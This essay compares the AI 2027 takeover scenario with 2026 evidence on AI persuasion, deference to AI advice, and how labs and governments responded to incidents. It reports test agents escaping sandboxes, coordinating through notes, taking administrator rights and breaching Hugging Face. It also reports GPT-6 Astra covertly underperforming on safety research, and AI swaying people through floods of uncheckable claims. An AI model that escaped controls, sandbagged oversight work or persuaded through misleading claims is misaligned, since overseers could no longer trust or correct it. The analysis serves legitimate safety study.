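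Together, the games support the claim that race pressure can be enough to make people deploy a dangerous AI, but not that it is always enough. They provide very little evidence about how much a persuasive AI would add.

### How persuasive AI is now

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. Across four experiments, the AI systems and humans tried to persuade 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations. The researchers work at Oxford, Stanford, the London School of Economics and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

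In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged written messages, typically for 14 minutes, with a partner who argued for the proposal, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was human. To isolate the effect of the argument, the team compared the results with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

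| Human persuaders | Points by which they raised agreement | Extra points achieved by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The tournament started with 1,154 people, and only about the top tenth faced the AI. The canvassers had typically held around 10,000 conversations in their careers. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

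For the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more factual claims, but they improved by only one point, which may have been chance. The researchers also estimated the effect of each human persuader in the first two experiments. The best, a coached debater, moved people by 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for the AI.

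The fourth experiment measured behavior by giving people a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a canvasser. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. They increased the average gift by nearly 7 pence, and the AI by 21 pence.

Whether this counts as superpersuasion depends on what "well beyond" the best humans means. In written conversation, the AI moved opinions about 50% further than elite debaters did before their coaching, and raised three times as much money as professionals. These results weaken the argument that AI would surpass people at persuasion late because evolution has made people so good at it. Alexander's team only weakly predicted superhuman persuasion, which now seems too cautious, at least for text. But a shift of 13 points on a 100-point scale is far from being able to convince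 anyone of anything. Many participants moved a little, and many opponents remained opposed.

### More words, less truth

The AI in these experiments won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. Alexander, by contrast, imagined a superhuman persuader as someone a step more charismatic than Steve Jobs.

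Hackenburg and colleagues tested this by making the AI write messages as short as the coached debaters', with similar delays. Its lead over them disappeared. It made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and people thought its arguments were weaker and that they had learned less from it. They also found it less enjoyable and felt less understood, but those ratings fell only about half as much.

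Across the groups of humans and AIs, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted very well how far opinions moved, while the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. The share of claims that were false had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

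An earlier study led by Hackenburg, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), tested 19 models on about 77,000 people to find out what makes an AI persuasive. Training a model to persuade and telling it to fill its messages with facts and evidence increased persuasion more than making the model bigger or tailoring its arguments to the listener. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. The 2026 experiments used the same information-heavy approach. Accuracy varied widely in those experiments, and some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, so an AI can be persuasive without being dishonest.

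In the stories, then, the most convincing part of superhuman persuasion so far is closer to Agent-5's flood of helpful information than to its lovable personality. An AI that gives its listeners a lot of information they can't check does not need much charm to persuade them. Limiting how much and how fast an AI adviser can write might therefore protect officials better than training them to resist flattery. But the limit would also make the adviser much less useful, and few governments in a race would want to be the first to adopt it.

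Most of the effect also wears off. In September 2026 the researchers questioned 2,782 people from the first three experiments again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, a follow-up with a new £1 bonus found no lasting effect from either the AI or the human persuaders.

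This matters more for Agent-5, which has to keep officials' trust for more than two years, than for a committee that votes the same afternoon. But Agent-5 talks to officials for hours every day, whereas most participants had only a few short conversations. Nobody yet knows whether the effects of repeated conversations would add up or people would get used to them. The experiments ended in May 2026, and newer models may do better.

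### Following bad advice

An AI can also influence a decision without arguing for a policy. Agent-5's overseers mostly come to it for help, and the risk is that they accept its answer without checking. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested something close to this in 2023 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Consultants who could use GPT-4 worked faster and better on several ordinary business tasks. But on a problem the researchers had chosen because the AI tended to get it wrong, consultants with access to it were 19 percentage points less likely to find the right answer than those who worked alone.

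The consultants were skilled professionals who had the relevant information, and GPT-4 was wrong but had not been built to mislead them. The experiment therefore supports the part of the story in which deference is enough to cause a bad decision. It is weaker evidence about how people treat an AI they have reason to suspect, because the consultants had no special reason to distrust GPT-4.

Officials have made similar mistakes outside the laboratory. British police supported a ban on visiting fans of an Israeli football club with evidence that included an earlier match in Britain, which an AI had invented. The police chief left his post after the mistake came out. Nobody had been trying to deceive the police, and the error was easy to expose because anyone could look up whether the match had taken place, whereas the committee in *AI 2027* has no such way to check what Agent-5 is thinking.

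### From a survey participant to the Oversight Committee

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48 percent of participants who initially opposed a proposal supported it after talking to the AI. Between 24 and 34 percent did so after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group.

Suppose six of the committee's ten members want to slow down, as in the slowdown ending, and a persuader needs to win over two of them. If each member changed sides independently at these rates, an AI would succeed about 87 percent of the time and a human 44 to 66 percent of the time. A capable human advocate therefore also has a good chance when the vote is this close, and OpenBrain's chief executive and his allies are already arguing for Agent-4.

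The real chances would almost certainly be lower for both. Survey participants have little reason to defend an opinion on a policy they may hardly have thought about, and nobody in the conversation argues the other side. The committee also hears from the safety team, and its members know far more about their subject. The AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among participants who knew more about an issue, at 5.4 points instead of 7.0, though this comparison covers only the range of knowledge found in the general public.

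The committee has also heard that the speaker may be working against it. In earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, labelling a message as AI-written did not make it less persuasive, but a label only identifies the writer. A warning that the writer may be lying to stay in power gives people a reason to discount everything it says, and these experiments did not include such a warning. They also paired strangers, and people may give more weight to a colleague they have known for years. That could help the safety team in October and Agent-5 a year later.

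Committee members can also refuse to talk to the AI, while the participants had agreed to a conversation and received payment for it. In October 2027, a suspicious member could ignore anything from Agent-4. By December, the AI has a chance to persuade officials because it is their best adviser, and they would lose its advice if they ignored it.

A closer test would give experienced officials a file like the safety team's, with ambiguous evidence against an AI and a rival two months behind. Some groups would decide by themselves, some would hear a human argue for keeping the AI, and others would hear from the AI itself. Other groups would repeat all three arrangements with the rival two years behind. If most groups voted to keep the AI only when the rival was close, regardless of who had spoken to them, that would favor race pressure as the explanation. If the AI won over groups that the human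 advocate could not, even with the rival far behind, persuasion would explain much more of the decision.

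## How companies and governments have treated real warning signs

Nobody has run that experiment, but since May 2026 AI companies have had to decide what to do about models that broke out of their test environments, and governments have had to decide whether to slow the companies down. None of the incidents involved an AI suspected of planning a takeover, so in that respect they were less alarming than the OpenBrain memo. But the evidence for some of them was much stronger, because the models had already done the damage.

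### The alarms before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were taking a cybersecurity test inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and were looking for the answers. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI dates the first warning signs to May.

On 8 May, an agent with a task that was impossible without internet access tried to break into Artifactory, a service that supplied agents with software packages. It failed, but within a week other agents were leaving notes there asking each other for files. By 26 May, some had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, and around that time an OpenAI team noticed both the notes and the forbidden access. A month later, agents gave themselves administrator rights. A security monitor raised an alarm on 27 June,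 and staff traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The agents' activity crashed Artifactory on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered how far the agents had got, took the service offline, fixed the vulnerabilities it knew about and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents got out again the next day, and by 13 July they had broken into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the entire intrusion. OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own tests until 20 July.

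OpenAI blocked the routes the agents had used, but the agents kept looking for a way out and found another. This looks a lot like OpenBrain's habit of patching bad behavior without knowing whether it has fixed the cause. It also resembles what Vaughan found at NASA, where each problem got a technical fix and work went on.

OpenAI's account of these decisions mentions neither race pressure nor persuasion. The company says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know how significant the agents' messages were, and that in hindsight some early signals could have triggered a faster response. So the main problem seems to have been that a warning known to some employees did not reach the people who could have acted on it. But OpenAI wrote this account, and if someone had kept a test running to meet a release date, the company might not have said so.

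### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI acted much more firmly once the intrusion was public. The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company had never planned to release. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, quotes OpenAI as saying it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". This decision is the closest real counterpart to shutting down Agent-4, but it was easier because OpenAI had other strong models and no product depended on the prototype.

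On 18 August, OpenAI announced a broader slowdown. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it looked for more evidence of alignment in smaller runs. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the intrusion and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be capable enough at hacking to count as "Critical", the highest danger level in its safety policy.

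The company also wrote a rule for future alarms. If its monitoring finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas OpenBrain puts it on people who doubt its AI. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it watches.

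The rule was soon tested. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to be searching an offline copy of the web found a gap in the network filter and sent questions to a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. ChatGPT and its other public services kept running. According to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), the affected run's training already penalised escapes of this kind, but OpenAI decided not to restart it and to begin a new run with more alignment measures.

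The pause lasted until 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the conditions the company now works under. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes them in detail in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access, behind three layers of isolation, and has its strongest models keep trying to break through them. It monitors everything these models do in research. A central control system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. A model has to pass tests of its alignment and of how easily people can monitor it before employees can use it in their ordinary work, where it can reach the internet and the company's code. Public release requires further tests.

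The switch is fast, but people still have to decide to use it. In September, the monitoring system detected the agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for two and a half hours. If the 30-minute rule applied to that alarm, staff exceeded the limit by about two hours.

These pauses are evidence against the race ending of *AI 2027*, in which OpenBrain applies quick fixes and continues at nearly full speed. OpenAI stopped valuable work, at what it called "great cost", while its competitors kept going. The September pause is stronger evidence than the July one. In July, an outside company had already reported the attack to the police, so OpenAI had little choice but to act. In September, OpenAI's own monitors caught a less serious breach, and it still paused all of its most capable models.

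Yet OpenAI kept using models it had reason to distrust. It says it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm in research, so it relies mostly on isolation and monitoring. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that chief executive Sam Altman described the company's unreleased models as showing "various degrees of misalignment". Continuing to train them counts as capitulation in the neutral sense used here, though OpenAI has much better safeguards than OpenBrain has in the race ending. OpenAI's approach is closer to that of the committee in the slowdown ending, which keeps Agent-4 running under restrictions while researchers investigate.

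Astra shows how short the interruption was. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, confirmed that the model was the first to meet the Critical threshold, and the company released it as GPT-6 Astra the same month. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does not forbid this, but it requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the danger, including during development. An internal group recommends what is sufficient, and OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject its advice, overseen by a board committee. The leaders who decide whether the safeguards are good enough are therefore also the people who most want to release the model, which makes motivated reasoning easy.

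### Rivals as a reason not to stop

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, did not follow it in August. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and said that a pause was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. That argument, which may have been right, was based on evidence about risk rather than on the race. But Anthropic also reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and disclosed three cases in which its models had got out of a test environment after a partner set up the network wrongly. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic responded by moving about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work, freezing some of its training environments and suspending inessential training.

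In "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July, more than 1,200 people at the leading AI companies had already called on the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They did not ask any company to slow down yet. Experts told Nolan that no company could credibly slow down alone without losing ground to less cautious competitors.

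By September, the people making this argument were also saying the danger was close. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. But he stayed, saying he believed Anthropic was trying its best.

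Hubinger and Pachocki resemble the researchers in Mukobi's story who accept the danger and keep working because they would rather their own company got there first. Nobody needs to persuade such people that AI is safe. Motivated reasoning about the risk is therefore hard to accept as an explanation for their public statements, though people can also be too lenient when judging whether their own company is the responsible one.

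The argument that nobody can stop alone is also convenient for a company that would rather not stop. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. The cost of audits and a wish to avoid outside control explain this better than fear of American competitors, who would face the same requirement. But a company could also argue that audits would slow the whole country down in its competition with China.

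OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed their safety policies to account for competition. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 to say that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards at "a level more protective" (*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy weakened its commitment to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace.

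These changes are the most direct evidence of race pressure inside the companies, because the companies cited competitors in writing and were not improvising in an emergency. However, the changes allow looser practice without requiring it, and OpenAI's practice became stricter in the summer of 2026.

The same 2025 revision removed persuasion from the dangers that OpenAI's framework covers. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that the company might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its rules on how customers use its models. Under the revised framework, a superpersuasive AI would not reach the High or Critical level through that ability alone, which would be a serious gap if Agent-5's charm were the main danger.

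Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, makes it harder for AI companies to slow down together. Amodei asked the government for a narrow exemption so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. On 18 September, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Fear of a lawsuit can therefore keep a company racing even if it thinks its competitors would also be willing to slow down. *AI 2027* avoids this problem by having the President order the other companies to merge into OpenBrain.

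### Washington and Beijing

American officials have been more willing to restrict particular models than to slow the whole field. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided it had similar capabilities. The government can evidently hold back a leading product during a race with China. But it was worried about who might get the models and what people might do with them, not about the models' own goals. Export controls are also partly a way of staying ahead in the race.

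In September, the administration rejected a general slowdown in AI. "We can't pause," said Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, because China would not. If China pulled ahead on AI, he added, "nothing else matters". Taken literally, this makes the expected loss from pausing, *R* in the earlier decision model, larger than any loss from keeping a misaligned AI, so no warning sign could justify pausing unilaterally. But Bessent was speaking about AI in general, and he might answer differently about a particular suspect model, such as the one in the OpenBrain memo.

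President Trump gave a different reason later that month. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that Trump believes fears about AI are overblown. He told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes", and that people wanted to stop its progress "because we're leading China by a lot". His argument depends on America being far ahead, whereas Bessent's depends on China being able to overtake it. OpenBrain's leaders switch between the same two arguments in October and November 2027, and reach the same conclusion each time. Kokotajlo and colleagues published those scenes more than a year before either man spoke, so this part of their portrayal of American officials has held up well.

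The two governments have nevertheless begun to talk. When Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in September, he agreed to share information on the dangers of AI and to coordinate safety efforts. The United States then announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. After the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. According to Voice of America, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this.

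Keeping humans involved in military decisions would address the moment in *AI 2027* when the generals hand over to Agent-5, but an unwritten promise to do so is easy to drop when someone warns of a Chinese first strike. Neither meeting produced a limit on AI development. The United States and China also reach no deal in the story's 2027, but in both endings AIs help them negotiate one later.

Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that a joint slowdown doesn't have to wait for technology that could detect cheating, as many people think it does. They propose that each country send inspectors into the other's leading AI companies, with access to the buildings, internal messages, computer logs and code. They answer the objection that this would expose trade secrets by saying that states can steal these fairly easily anyway. They compare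 the plan to the American and Russian inspections that counted warheads at each other's bases. If they are right, Bessent's problem has a solution, and only the political will to use it is missing.

Choussat and Khoja suggest that inspectors could use AI agents to get through so many records, either the company's own agents or trusted outside ones. Allowing the company's own agents is a weakness that bears on evidence control, because those agents might be what the inspectors should worry about.

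### Two cases closer to AI influence

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter people too much, which was a warning sign of sorts. In August, the company launched GPT-5 and removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some wrote as though they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers.

This partly resembles officials' fondness for Agent-5 in *AI 2027*, since people's attachment to an AI changed what a company did with it. But the people attached to GPT-4o were customers, and the executives who made the decision had to consider angry subscribers. The model did not argue with OpenAI's leaders, and nobody has shown that it was trying to stay in use. Its warmth came from training that rewarded responses people liked. Commercial incentives are the simplest explanation for why OpenAI gave in to its users.

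The case still suggests a way for an AI to gain protection without persuading any officials. A model with hundreds of millions of users who are fond of it would be hard to withdraw, even if the company's leaders distrusted it. Agent-4 never has this advantage because the public cannot use it. Agent-5 has it from 2028, and so do the copies of Sable-mini that befriend lonely people.

OpenAI reported a more worrying finding in November 2026. According to *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, GPT-6 Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research without saying so. Staff had watched it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks that differed only in their stated purpose. Astra completed about 16 percent of the graded items when the stated purpose was improving AI capabilities and about 10 percent when it was safety research. An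 earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

The behavior closely resembles that of Agent-4, which the OpenBrain team first suspects of doing alignment tasks badly on purpose. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and the company did not find the exact cause.

However, the drop may have a more innocent explanation. It coincided with ethical doubts on the model's part, and some of the tasks did sound dubious, such as teaching other models to evade monitors. OpenAI says it would arguably have been right to refuse many of these tasks openly. On that view, Astra may have had no larger aim, and its fault was hiding its objection, which is still serious in a model that people use for safety research.

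Astra's behavior was closer to evidence control than to persuasion. It didn't argue that it was safe or ask anyone to keep using it. Safety research is one way a company learns whether its models are dangerous, so if a model quietly does that research badly, a promising method may look like a failure, or a test may miss a fault. Nobody has shown that this distorted a decision at OpenAI. The company found and published the problem, though it also released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in the same month.

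Such behavior would matter more as AI does more of a company's safety work. OpenAI wrote in August that it expected models to soon do most of its security work, "including defending against other models". Automated investigators already read through its models' activity and decide what to pass on to people. They rely partly on the models' written reasoning, which does not always reflect a model's real motives, as Pachocki acknowledged to Fortune in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Humans cannot read fast enough to do this work themselves, which is also why OpenBrain has Agent-3 watch Agent-4. Agent-3 does raise the alarm, so the arrangement can help, but it fails once the watchers become much weaker than the AI they watch or start working with it.

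### How far the record tests the stories

| Warning sign | Decision | Stated reason | Known AI influence on the people deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm over test agents, June 2026 | OpenAI continues the test | Staff judge that stopping is not required | None |
| Hugging Face intrusion and Astra's hacking ability, July and August 2026 | OpenAI shelves a prototype and pauses some training | Safeguards have to catch up | None |
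| Escapes from test environments, July and August 2026 | Anthropic suspends only inessential training | Its safeguards make a full pause unnecessary | None |
| Agent reaches the internet, September 2026 | OpenAI pauses work on its top models | An assumption in its safety case was false | None |
| Warnings from AI companies' own leaders, September 2026 | US government refuses to slow down | China would not stop, and America is ahead | None |
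| Astra's weak safety research, November 2026 | OpenAI publishes the finding and releases a successor | An open refusal would often have been right | None shown, but it may have distorted research |

The last column favors the race reading, but less than it seems. A company would probably not announce that an AI had talked its executives out of a pause, and the executives might not know. Staff at AI companies consult models all day. If those models behaved like Agent-3 and repeated the company's optimism, this would not appear in any incident report. But OpenAI did pause in August and September, so any AI that argued hard against those pauses failed. Hidden influence is therefore easier to imagine behind the decisions to continue.

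Today's models also differ from Agent-5 in the ways that matter most for the persuasion reading. They can shift opinions in a written conversation, but no official has yet depended for months on an adviser that is right about nearly everything. The record of 2026 can show that people sometimes continue without being persuaded, as they did in June and the US government did in September, but not how much difference a far better persuader would make.

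The pauses are harder to reconcile with a simple version of the race reading. In the 43 games of Intelligence Rising, no team delayed its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, yet OpenAI delayed training twice in one summer. Timing may explain the difference, since the players were about to finish the game and OpenAI was not about to finish anything so final. The real pauses were also short, at two weeks and eleven days, and each ended when the company had strengthened the systems around its models. In the decision model, *R* was small because OpenAI could expect to lose a few weeks rather than its place in the field.

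OpenAI gave up a prototype it never meant to sell and one training run it could repeat. No company has publicly faced a request like the OpenBrain safety team's, which would require a much larger sacrifice because nobody can say how long the search for a new design would take.

OpenAI also resembled the fictional OpenBrain in acting on proof but not on suspicion. In June, its staff kept a test going despite an alarm, which they could explain as a technical problem. Its leaders stopped work in July, after another company's servers had been broken into. An AI that avoided provable offences until it could commit them safely would get past both companies. September is an encouraging exception, because the breach did little harm and OpenAI still acted on what it revealed about its safeguards.

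OpenAI has since tried to make restraint less of a disadvantage for any single company. In a post quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to exceed a certain level of general capability until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. They would measure the level partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Davidmanheim objects that the scores are not comparable, because Anthropic's models split words into more pieces, which makes each piece easier to predict. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for labs to agree to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. They have not yet said where the first limit should be.

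Such a limit would be a better test than anything that happened in 2026. The first company to reach it would have to stop until the milestone was met, even with competitors close behind and no intrusion or other visible damage to justify the delay.
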